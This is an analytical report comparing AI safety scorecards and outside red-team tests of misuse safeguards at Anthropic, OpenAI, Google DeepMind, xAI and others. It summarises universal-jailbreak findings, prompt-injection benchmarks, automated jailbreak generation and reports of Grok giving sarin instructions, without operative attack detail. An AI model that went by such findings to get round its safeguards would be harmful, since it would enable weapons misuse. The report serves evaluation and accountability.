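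Some of the gaps are also too small to mean much. The Index's averages for Safety Frameworks could have come from four reviewers. If they did, one reviewer giving a C+ (2.3) instead of a B- (2.7) would be enough to put OpenAI 0.10 behind Anthropic, and one more such grade would put Google DeepMind 0.10 behind OpenAI. Stein-Perlman calls his scores and weights "largely judgment calls", so the three-point gap between Google DeepMind and xAI means little.

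The scorecards agree most clearly that Anthropic and OpenAI rank well above xAI. The order of the top three has also stayed the same in the Index's overall scores. In July 2026, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek.

### Is Google DeepMind near the leaders or near xAI?

The next table shows where Google DeepMind stood between xAI (0%) and Anthropic (100%) on each measure.

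| Measure | Google DeepMind's position |
|---|---|
| Index, Safety Frameworks, July 2025 | 0% |
| Index, Safety Frameworks, December 2025 | 83% |
| SaferAI, total, July 2025 | 12% |
| SaferAI, total, after the October 2025 update | 22% |
| SaferAI, safeguards on the service only | 100% |
| AI Lab Watch, misuse prevention, September 2025 | 23% |

SaferAI and the Index's reviewers reached very different results from the same document, the framework Google DeepMind published in September. The Index's December score is much more favorable than SaferAI's July total, but the new framework doesn't explain the difference, because SaferAI scored it too and the company's total stayed at 20%.

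Part of the reason is that governance, where Google DeepMind scored low, counts for a quarter of SaferAI's total, while the Index's reviewers could give it as little weight as they liked. Without governance, SaferAI's averages would be 33% for OpenAI, 29% for Anthropic, 23% for Google DeepMind and 16% for xAI, which would put Google DeepMind about halfway between xAI and Anthropic.

The two teams also read the governance passages differently. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the framework refers to several internal bodies that review and approve the company's response to a warning. SaferAI found that a general phrase had replaced the names of three councils.

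The Index's reviewers praised Google DeepMind for covering more kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues also found that, of the twelve companies they assessed, only Google DeepMind covered all four of the risk areas they looked for. But this coverage accounts for only part of one quarter of their total score.

On misuse safeguards, the disagreement is between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 40% for safeguards on its service, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, while AI Lab Watch gave it 4% for misuse prevention. These results are compatible because Google DeepMind's written plans for preventing misuse were about as good as those of its two main rivals, but it had shown much less of what it actually did.

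### Does Meta outrank Google DeepMind?

SaferAI scored Meta above Google DeepMind, 22% to 20% in July and 21% to 20% later. The Index scored Google DeepMind well above Meta overall, 1.76 to 1.06 in July and 2.08 to 1.10 in December, and AI Lab Watch also scored it higher, 21% to 5%.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes scenarios in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe and is more specific about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind more often writes that it "may" do something. The Index and AI Lab Watch also count safety research and model cards, and Google DeepMind has more of both.

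SaferAI's ranking depends on a small difference in scores. In the later scores, Meta was six points ahead on risk analysis, four on governance and one on risk identification, but seven behind on risk treatment, which covers safeguards. Since each part counts for a quarter, Meta's overall lead was (6 + 4 + 1 − 7) / 4, or one point.

Meta trailed on misuse safeguards even in SaferAI's ratings. It scored 10% for protecting model weights, while Google DeepMind scored 25%. For safeguards on its service, Meta scored no more than 30%, compared with Google DeepMind's 40%. Meta's promise to test those safeguards against attacks covered only models it was not considering for external release.

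Meta had also published the weights of its flagship model. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), reviewers criticized this because it lets attackers remove a model's protections. SaferAI rates only frameworks, so it could not take the release into account. So none of the three trackers gives a good reason to think Meta was better than Google DeepMind at preventing misuse.

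### What happens when a company publishes nothing?

SaferAI scores gaps in a framework as 0% but does not rate companies without a framework. Its ratings therefore omit six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit but had not published it. A company can avoid a bad score from SaferAI by not writing a framework.

On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman gives companies points only for what is public. In July, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek all scored 0% for misuse prevention. A zero could mean that a company had no safeguards or that it had not described them.

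The Index is less predictable. DeepSeek had no safety framework in either edition, yet its Safety Frameworks score rose from 0 in July to 0.55 in December. Anthropic and OpenAI gained about as much without changing their frameworks, so the December reviewers may have been more generous. The December grading sheets also described Chinese regulation, which may have helped DeepSeek.

How scorecards treat missing disclosures matters most for Google DeepMind. Semafor reported that the company objected in July that SaferAI had not considered all of its safety work. SaferAI had deliberately left some of it out. But counting everything the company had published would not have helped it much on misuse, because it kept its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think private.

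### How far is the best company from adequate?

Anthropic's framework earned 66% of the points needed for an A in the December Index. SaferAI gave the company 35%, and AI Lab Watch gave it 14% for misuse prevention. These figures are not directly comparable because each scorecard defines full marks differently.

SaferAI would give full marks only to a company with exemplary commitments on every criterion, a standard based on industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues call this an "aspirational benchmark" and write that low scores may be natural in such a young field. AI Lab Watch would give full marks only to a company that was ready for models that can enable a catastrophe. The Index's scale is easier, since even a framework with minor gaps can get a B.

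If full marks from SaferAI meant the 53% that the companies' best practices combined would have earned in July, the two trackers would compare as follows:

| Company | SaferAI, as a share of best practices combined | Index, December, as a share of an A |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 66% | 66% |
| OpenAI | 62% | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | 38% | 61% |
| xAI | 34% | 38% |

Apart from Google DeepMind, the two columns almost match. The match is partly luck, because nobody designed the Index's scale around best practices. But it shows that a difference as large as the one between 35% and 66% can come entirely from what counts as full marks.

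The three scorecards agreed more closely in their written verdicts than in their numerical scores. SaferAI rated every company "weak" or worse, and the Future of Life Institute concluded that even the strongest companies were "far from meeting adequate safety expectations". Stein-Perlman was the exception on misuse, where he gave the lowest scores but wrote fairly favorable verdicts on Anthropic and OpenAI.

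The Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) seems to contradict him, but its verdict on Anthropic's classifiers comes from the domain on existential safety, which concerns the control of future AI systems. Reviewers counted the classifiers among several "constructive attempts" that they nevertheless judged "entirely inadequate." A classifier may be good at stopping someone who wants help with a bioweapon and still not protect against a highly capable model with aims of its own.

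### How independent is the agreement?

The Index and SaferAI published their results on the same day, 17 July 2025, and their results on safety frameworks came from the same analysis. Semafor nevertheless wrote that SaferAI's report "aligns with a similar analysis" from the Future of Life Institute, and MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) presented the findings as those of two monitoring bodies.

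For the July edition of its Index, the Future of Life Institute imported SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks, including the percentage scores. The Index's reviewers then gave the letter grades. The Institute attributed any differences from SaferAI's results to the weights its reviewers applied.

For the December edition, the Future of Life Institute took only the set of indicators from SaferAI and left all the scoring to its own reviewers. (One passage still credits SaferAI with the "comprehensive analysis" in this domain, probably because the Institute reused the wording from July.)

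Both editions of the Index also used Stein-Perlman's list of the companies' technical safety research as evidence for the Existential Safety domain. In December the Institute added newer research and companies he had not covered. The Index's reviewers graded this domain too. Neither edition mentions using his scores for misuse prevention.

If the July reviewers relied heavily on SaferAI's analysis, their grades should follow its totals. The table compares the July grades with SaferAI's totals, then the December Index grades with SaferAI's updated totals.

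| Company | SaferAI, July | Index, July | SaferAI, later | Index, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 2.15 | 34% | 2.65 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.00 | 33% | 2.55 |
| Meta | 22% | 1.50 | 21% | 1.62 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.50 | 20% | 2.45 |
| xAI | 18% | 1.50 | 16% | 1.50 |

The July Index scores closely follow SaferAI's totals. For every company, multiplying the SaferAI percentage by 0.04 and adding 0.7 gives a number within 0.1 of the Index score. Anthropic's 35% from SaferAI, for example, gives 35 × 0.04 + 0.7 = 2.10, and its Index score was 2.15.

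A formula can easily fit five companies in two clusters, so the fit doesn't prove that reviewers copied SaferAI. They may have read its analysis and agreed with it. Either way, the July grades add little independent support to SaferAI's ranking.

In December the reviewers no longer had SaferAI's percentages to consult. Their grades for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI still followed SaferAI's totals, but their grade for Google DeepMind was higher than its total would suggest. A straight line fitted to the other four companies predicts a grade of about 1.7, and Google DeepMind received 2.45.

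This makes the December agreement on those four companies more informative than the July agreement. The December grades still aren't fully independent of SaferAI's, because the reviewers used SaferAI's criteria and six of the eight had seen its percentages when they graded the July edition.

AI Lab Watch provides the most independent confirmation, because Stein-Perlman chose his own criteria and did his own scoring. There is some overlap here too, since Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch when they report that Grok 4 exceeded the limits on hacking ability in xAI's draft framework, but they did not use this in their scores.

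The main similarity between the three scorecards is that they all depend on what the companies publish. If a company overstates how well its classifiers work, all three may give it too much credit, and their agreement will not reveal the mistake.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The three scorecards can be checked against a fourth, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose about their models. The researchers, from Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, used 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, such as data and energy, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use after release.

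The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI, they collected the information themselves. They then sent their findings to the companies for comment.

Five indicators concern safeguards built into or around the model. They ask whether a company discloses:

- which safeguards it added after the main training
- which risk each one addresses
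- how well they work
- the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests
- how it prevents theft of the model weights

Other indicators cover misuse incidents and how the company enforces its rules for users.

The average company scored 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, when the indicators were different. xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, tied for the lowest score at 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

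Within that group, Anthropic finished ahead of OpenAI. It disclosed everything OpenAI did except a bug bounty and a policy on keeping and deleting user data, so it did at least as well as OpenAI on all five indicators for safeguards. Anthropic did this without preparing its own report, although companies that prepared one generally scored higher.

Google also finished ahead of OpenAI, unlike in the three trackers' rankings at the start of this section. (Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.) Google probably ranked higher here because most of the 100 indicators have nothing to do with misuse. A company can be fairly open about its products and data while publishing very little about its weapons safeguards, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The reversal is also some evidence that the three trackers were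 not simply rewarding companies for general openness.

The scorecards disagreed about bug bounties. In their transparency index, Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for its bounty and Anthropic none, while the Index's December reviewers praised the breadth of Anthropic's. The difference may be one of definition, since the transparency index counts only public programs that cover the model.

A near-perfect score is also more achievable here than in SaferAI's ratings, since IBM scored 95. The large AI companies could evidently disclose much more than they do. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to rank high.

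## Do the grades show how well the safeguards work?

For the most part, they don't. The three scorecards mostly measure how much a company discloses and how good its plan is, rather than how well its safeguards hold up when someone attacks them.

| What a grade can measure | The question behind it | Where the scorecards measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Has the company published enough for outsiders to judge? | AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims; the Index's Information Sharing and part of its Risk Assessment |
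| Plan | Would the safeguards be good enough if the company kept its promises? | SaferAI; the Index's Safety Frameworks |
| Strength under attack | How hard is it to get dangerous help despite the safeguards? | Some of the tests in the Index's Current Harms; Stein-Perlman's few prompts to Grok 4 |

A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind's written plans for safeguards on its service as highly as Anthropic's, but outsiders had no figures on how well those safeguards worked on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI's plan scored badly, but Grok 4 refused more dangerous virology questions than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

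A company's disclosures give evidence of how strong its safeguards are when they include the results of a serious attack on its own product. Anthropic published the results of its jailbreaking contest, and OpenAI published the seven universal jailbreaks that outside testers found in ChatGPT Agent. But Anthropic's contest tested older classifiers and OpenAI's testers broke early versions of the product, so neither result measures the safeguards that the public got.

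### What the Future of Life Institute cannot check

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it relies mainly on public information, which makes it hard to tell a company with poor safeguards from one that describes good safeguards poorly. It cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It called this "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved" and repeated the point in December.

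The limitation matters most for numbers that only the company can produce. OpenAI reported that its fast classifier for ChatGPT Agent caught 96% of biological content in tests. If the true figure had been 80%, the reviewers could not have noticed.

Outside testers could fill some of this gap, but they are not entirely free to publish what they find. According to the Future of Life Institute's December edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged that outside evaluators face restrictions on what they can publish before a model's release. Google DeepMind also said that it pays its evaluators. Among the eight companies, only Z.ai let evaluators publish without censorship. Payment is the smaller problem, since skilled testers are expensive and somebody has to pay them. Delaying publication also makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but it means outsiders learn about a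 weak safeguard only once the model is in use, if at all.

The grades are least informative about how well companies protect their model weights. The Future of Life Institute cannot assess this directly, so it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. That is a poor substitute, because those risks concern whether a model can help hackers, not whether hackers can steal it. Independent tests don't help much either, because outsiders can try to jailbreak a released model but can't lawfully try to steal one.

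### The attack tests inside the Index

In Current Harms, the Future of Life Institute set out to grade results instead of commitments or processes. It used two attack tests for the July edition.

The UK AI Security Institute ran one of the two tests as a public contest on Gray Swan Arena, a platform for attacking AI models. Contestants tried to manipulate AI agents (models that carry out tasks using other software) into acts such as leaking confidential information. Cisco ran the other test with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, who drew its 50 harmful prompts at random from HarmBench.

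The July figures in the table show the share of conversations (Gray Swan) or prompts (Cisco) in which an attack worked. The last column comes from the benchmarks that replaced both tests in December. Lower figures are better throughout.

| Developer | Gray Swan contest (July) | Cisco (July) | Agent Red Teaming (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.45% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 36% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 40.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
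| OpenAI | 2.46% (o3) | 86% (GPT-4o), 26% (o1-preview) | 54.0 (GPT-5) |
| Google DeepMind | Not tested | 64% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 90.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| xAI | 4.14% (Grok 3) | Not tested | 65.0 (Grok 4) |

The columns measure different things, so the table doesn't mean that Claude became easier to attack between July and December.

Neither July test covered all four developers, and neither was mainly about weapons. Cisco's prompts covered six kinds of harm, including chemical and biological weapons, so if they were spread evenly, only about eight were about weapons. With so few prompts, small differences between models mean little, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview differed by only five prompts. OpenAI's two models differed by 30, so OpenAI's result depended heavily on which model the researchers chose.

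The Gray Swan rates are low for a single conversation, but an attacker can always start another. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its agent testing with Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities.

The evidence could not fully support the July grades as the Future of Life Institute defined them. A B in Current Harms meant strong safety with serious harms well controlled. The institute gave OpenAI a B, although the same grading sheet showed that jailbreaks worked on 86% of prompts with GPT-4o.

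In December, benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) replaced the two tests, which nobody could repeat on newer models. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the center runs every model through the same tests itself, so the results are directly comparable.

Only two of its six tests, the virology test and Agent Red Teaming, directly concern misuse. Agent Red Teaming measures how well a model resists malicious users and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads. Its categories overlap with those of the Gray Swan contest. The other four tests cover overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful behaviour in text games.

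CAIS averages the scores from all six tests, where lower is better, and OpenAI (51.8) does slightly better than xAI (55.0). On the two misuse tests alone, Anthropic averages 36, xAI 60, OpenAI 73 and Google DeepMind 95.

These two tests are the closest the Index has to an independent check on the scorecards' rankings. They support Anthropic's first place, but Google DeepMind did worst on both, whereas all three scorecards put xAI last of the four on the measures closest to misuse. This doesn't prove that the scorecards ranked those two companies in the wrong order, because Google DeepMind had not concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed the weapons safeguards it added to Deep Think. A ranking based on documents is a poor way to predict how a particular model will respond to an attack.

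Replacing the July tests was reasonable, since by December their results would have applied to models one or two generations old. But the benchmarks that replaced them are fixed, so companies can prepare for them, and they don't change after a failed attack the way a person's approach would. One reviewer told the Future of Life Institute that the benchmarks are narrow and sometimes gamed, and might not reflect real-world risk.

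### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The best public evidence on how strong safeguards are comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't grade companies. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 leading models.

The institute's experts test safeguards by posing as attackers and looking for a universal jailbreak. They found one for every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers that were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

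With one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse that was already public. With another model, released six months later, the work required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well.

Part of the 40-fold gap could be a difference between companies rather than progress over six months. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents it as an improvement "between model generations", which might suggest successive models from one company. But the UK AI Security Institute mentions only two leading systems and doesn't say whether the same developer made both. It also found that two recent models from different companies took very different amounts of time to jailbreak for the same kind of request.

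Separate evidence suggests some progress. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that developers were combining several layers of safeguards and that prompt injections were succeeding less often.

#### Can anyone check the grades against these results?

The UK AI Security Institute names neither model and says it does not intend to compare models or developers, so outsiders cannot check the grades against the result. The grades would look rather accurate if the ten-minute model came from xAI, but if it came from a company with a C+, that company's grade was badly misleading.

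The seven-hour model, the better defended of the two, may well have come from OpenAI or Anthropic, which would fit the scorecards' rankings, but this is a guess. The institute mentions a training method from OpenAI and classifiers from Anthropic as examples of the safeguards behind the progress, and it has voluntary collaborations with both companies. There is no similar hint about who made the ten-minute model.

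Anonymity probably helps the institute get access, since companies that feared a public ranking might stop cooperating. But a company can publish its own result, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Agent. If all four developers published how much time experts need to jailbreak their current models, readers would learn more about misuse safeguards than from any of the 2025 grades.

One number per company still wouldn't be enough, because protection varies so much by subject. In his December talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK institute said that a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. A company's average refusal rate across all kinds of harm can therefore be a bad guide to its weapons safeguards, and good weapons safeguards don't mean that the company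 has dealt with fraud or hacking.

Protection also varies between a company's own models. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them and which models it chooses to give its best defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from the institute's public contest, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. So a good result for one model is weak evidence about the company's next model, unless the company keeps the same safeguards and continues to improve them.

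#### What does seven hours buy?

Seven hours of an expert's time isn't much protection by itself. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and other attackers can then use it with almost no effort until the company notices and fixes the flaw. The time to a first jailbreak also doesn't measure how quickly the company would detect the attack or ban the account.

However, the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. It also cautions that the timing comparison measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers were accurate or a novice could understand them. The same caution applies to the virology test in the Index. Even with internet access, expert virologists average only about 22% on questions in their own specialties, according to Epoch AI, so a model that answers every question may still get many wrong.

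The UK AI Security Institute sees safeguards as a way to gain time, not to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly and somebody will eventually release one without good protection. The institute cites outside estimates that models with freely available weights trail the best closed models by four to eight months. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise. On this view, good safeguards on a closed model might give society several months to prepare, a benefit that none of the three scorecards measures.

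The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak by hand is now a less useful measure of protection. On 17 February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software can find jailbreaks, expert time may greatly overstate how well a system is protected. The 2025 grades came too early to reflect this.

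### How documents can mislead graders

Graders who rely on documents may underrate a company's safeguards. A precise description of what a classifier blocks would help people evade it, so a developer has a good reason to keep some details private. The UK AI Security Institute likewise withholds the details of its high-risk tests. Google DeepMind may have had strong safeguards on Deep Think and lost credit because it described them briefly.

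Security can justify keeping some details of safeguards private. But without explaining how its filters work, a developer can still publish how long experts needed to break its safeguards, how often attacks succeed and how many harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures of this kind in 2025. It is fair to mark down a company that keeps both its methods and its results private, as long as readers understand that the low mark is for disclosure.

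A company can also look worse because it let outsiders search for flaws. The UK AI Security Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. A grader who only counted known flaws would rank both companies below one that had never allowed outside testing.

Documents can also make safeguards look better than they are. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic published its second risk report, *Risk Report* (2026). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. It retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

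Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025. If the gap was in those classifiers, it must have covered November 2025, because every eleven-month period between May 2025 and August 2026 includes that month. The Index's reviewers were grading Anthropic then, and they gave it the best score in every domain. They could hardly have lowered its score for a problem that Anthropic itself had missed. How much the gap mattered depends on how many conversations went unchecked and whether anyone took advantage of it.

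Stein-Perlman had already wondered in August 2025 whether some companies' safeguards were on all the time. An attack test can easily miss this problem, because testers who attack a model while its classifiers are running learn how strong the classifiers are, but not what share of the company's traffic passes through them. Finding that share requires the company's internal records.

Even reviewers who see unpublished material may have to rely on the company's own account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their review covers misalignment, not misuse.

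## Did the developers respond?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering the AI Safety Index's survey between July and December 2025, which is the clearest effect the graders had on the four developers. The developers said little publicly about their grades. Two of the four had new safety frameworks by mid-2026, but the law explains the changes better than the scorecards do. None of the four set measurable thresholds and tied them to specific protections, which was the change reviewers most wanted on misuse safeguards.

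### Who answered the survey

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), three of the seven companies in the July 2025 edition responded: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 7 |
| December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 of 8 |
| July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 of 9 |

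Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies now took part, after showing little or no interest at first. The share of companies that answered rose from 43% to 63%, but then fell to 56%. Meta joined in 2026, but xAI stopped taking part, and Mistral, a French company new to the Index, did not answer.

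Answering the survey is also an easy way to cooperate, since companies may skip any question. In December the Future of Life Institute listed completing the survey among Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's improvements, so part of the progress it recorded was cooperation with the Index.

The December answers helped somewhat in judging outside tests. xAI reported that unnamed outsiders had tested Grok 4, and all four developers acknowledged limits on what their testers could publish. The 2026 answers, which the Future of Life Institute published with the July edition, go further, especially OpenAI's.

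For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards and some unpublished material, including the design of its monitors, its policy on biological content and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. With this access, testers can look for weak points directly instead of guessing, as someone with an ordinary account must. Gray Swan and FAR.AI also searched for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI did not say in the survey how many they found or how long it took.

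OpenAI also explained that outsiders may freely publish what they find by testing a released model. But a nondisclosure agreement covers results from testing before release, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards. It pointed out that METR had published its own report and had said that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions.

Another of OpenAI's answers depends on protecting the model weights. The Institute asked whether companies had fine-tuned their models on dangerous tasks before release, to see how much an attacker could make them do. OpenAI had done this for gpt-oss, whose weights it publishes, but not for GPT-5.5. It argued that testing a version that does not refuse requests is enough when the company keeps the weights. That is reasonable unless someone steals the weights, because the thief could then do the fine-tuning that OpenAI had not tried.

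Google DeepMind named three outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and said the tests covered CBRN weapons. It gave testers the model without the protections relevant to their field, which is the right way to measure the model's abilities but doesn't show how well the protections work. Anthropic named only the UK institute, for tests of hacking, and referred readers to its system cards for the rest.

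### What the companies said in public

The developers' statements to the press were short and general. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* quoted two responses to the December 2025 edition. OpenAI said that outside experts were helping it develop safeguards and that it tested its models thoroughly. Google said its Frontier Safety Framework sets out how the company finds and reduces severe risks.

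Neither company disputed a grade or took up a recommendation in these statements. Google's reply did not address the complaint of the reviewers, who had read the framework and found that it lacked measurable criteria. The Independent also asked Anthropic and xAI for comment, but its article contains no reply from either.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that SaferAI's ratings left out some of its safety work. The company could have described more of its existing practices in its next framework, but the one it published in September again scored 20%.

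Stein-Perlman wrote in September 2025 that xAI had not replied to his post about its framework. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic commented on Stein-Perlman's scorecard, but only asked why it had so many numbers.

xAI may have responded to Stein-Perlman by changing its product, since Grok 4 stopped complying with direct requests for sarin instructions soon after he found that it did. Of everything the developers did after the trackers' criticism, this is the best candidate for an improvement in an actual weapons safeguard. But xAI had already announced filters for chemical weapons, so it may simply have been finishing them.

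Mistral, which came last, was the only company that Axios quoted in reply to the July 2026 edition. It said that the Index penalises developers who release their model weights, and that its customers can add the safety controls they need. That may be a good answer for a bank or a hospital, but it does not help against misuse, because an attacker who downloads the weights will not add any controls.

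### What changed in the frameworks

xAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their frameworks soon after the July 2025 grades, xAI after five weeks and Google DeepMind after nine. The reviewers had told xAI to bring its draft up to its rivals' standard, so its finished framework looks like a response. But xAI had published the draft in February, and companies had begun promising such frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as METR notes. xAI probably would have published one anyway.

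The new documents did not closely follow the trackers' advice on safeguards. xAI dropped its draft's commitment to let outside experts attack its safeguards. The reviewers had asked Google DeepMind to publish results for models without guardrails, but its new framework mainly covered more kinds of risk. SaferAI found the new framework weaker on several points about misuse.

The next table compares the reviewers' December 2025 advice with the frameworks that the Institute's staff found in June 2026.

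| Developer | Advice on safeguards, December 2025 | Framework then | Framework in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Set measurable thresholds; give clearer evidence that safeguards work | Version 2.2 | Version 3.2 (April 2026), plus a separate compliance framework |
| OpenAI | Define when safeguards take effect; show that they can work in practice | Version 2 (April 2025) | Unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | Set measurable criteria and a procedure for acting on them | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
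| xAI | Set measurable thresholds, name people responsible and define procedures | August 2025 version | Unchanged |

OpenAI and xAI had not changed their frameworks in response to the advice. The reviewers repeated much of it in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute again told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable or quantitative. It told xAI to connect its thresholds, such as its limit on dangerous answers, to safeguards the company would have to apply.

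#### Anthropic

Anthropic partly followed the advice about evidence. Version 3 of its framework requires a risk report every three to six months, covering how its models could cause harm, what they can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The reports are a real improvement because a framework describes what a company intends to do, so it could not have revealed that problem.

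Anthropic did not follow the advice about measurable thresholds, and still describes its thresholds for weapons in words. In 2025 the Institute had also criticised the company for leaving ASL-4, the level of safeguards above ASL-3, undefined. For models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic now promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, across a wider range of uses. This is clearer than an undefined standard but may also be easier to meet.

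The new version also separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The more demanding industry recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of their model weights would make individuals and small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For known types of weapons, Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

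#### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework includes a lower tier of thresholds, for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. METR's December comparison, which covered version 3.0, mentions only the upper tier. When a model reaches either tier, the company develops safeguards and tests them with automated attacks, human testers and threat modelling. It adds a safety case only at the upper tier.

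The lower tier could make the company act earlier on misuse. But the framework still has no measurable standard for the safeguards, no named decision-maker and no audit. It uses RAND's security levels but adopts only their goals, not the concrete measures RAND lists for reaching them.

Google DeepMind also told the Institute that it now publishes fuller reports under its framework for new flagship models, such as Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro came out before the December grades, so those grades can't have prompted its release report, though the July grades might have.

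In the survey, the companies also reported how much of their frameworks they had put into practice. Google DeepMind answered "fully", Anthropic answered "substantially", and OpenAI said implementation was still in progress, a year after it published its framework. These answers are hard to compare because a framework that does not specify its safeguards is easier to implement in full.

### The July 2026 edition

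The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its fourth edition until 3 June 2026. Each cell in the table gives the December 2025 grade and then the July 2026 one.

| Company | Overall | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ 2.67 → C+ 2.66 | C+ → B- | B → C+ | C+ → B- |
| OpenAI | C+ 2.31 → C 2.28 | C+ → C+ | B → C+ | C- → C |
| Google DeepMind | C 2.08 → C 2.01 | C+ → C | C+ → C+ | C → C |
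| xAI | D 1.17 → F 0.65 | D+ → D | D → D- | F → F |

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means almost nothing, because its score dropped by only 0.03 and happened to cross the cutoff at 2.3. xAI's grade for Information Sharing fell much further, from C to D, in the edition for which it did not answer the survey. However, Z.ai's grade also fell to a D, even though it did answer.

The reviewers also faulted xAI because people had reportedly used Grok to mass-produce sexual abuse images of children and to undress people in photographs, including minors. The weapons filters that xAI announced in 2025 did not cover this misuse.

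#### The weakened promises to pause

The reviewers' most serious finding on safety frameworks was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. This affects misuse safeguards because, without such a commitment, a company can proceed even when its safeguards fall short of its own standard.

The four companies did not all do the same thing, or do it at the same time:

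- Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do.
- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in light of the risks from other companies' models. It must acknowledge this publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising and remain more protective than the others.
- Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions, according to the Institute. METR still counted the company among those with conditions for halting development in December 2025, which suggests that the change came with version 3.1.

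OpenAI's clause was already in the framework it published in April 2025, before either of that year's editions. The reviewers were right that the clause weakens the framework, but it was not a new retreat in 2026. xAI is not on the list of companies that retreated, but METR had found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework to begin with.

Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." The documents do not support a claim that strong. OpenAI's framework still requires sufficient safeguards before the company releases a model at the "High" threshold, and Google DeepMind's requires an internal body to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

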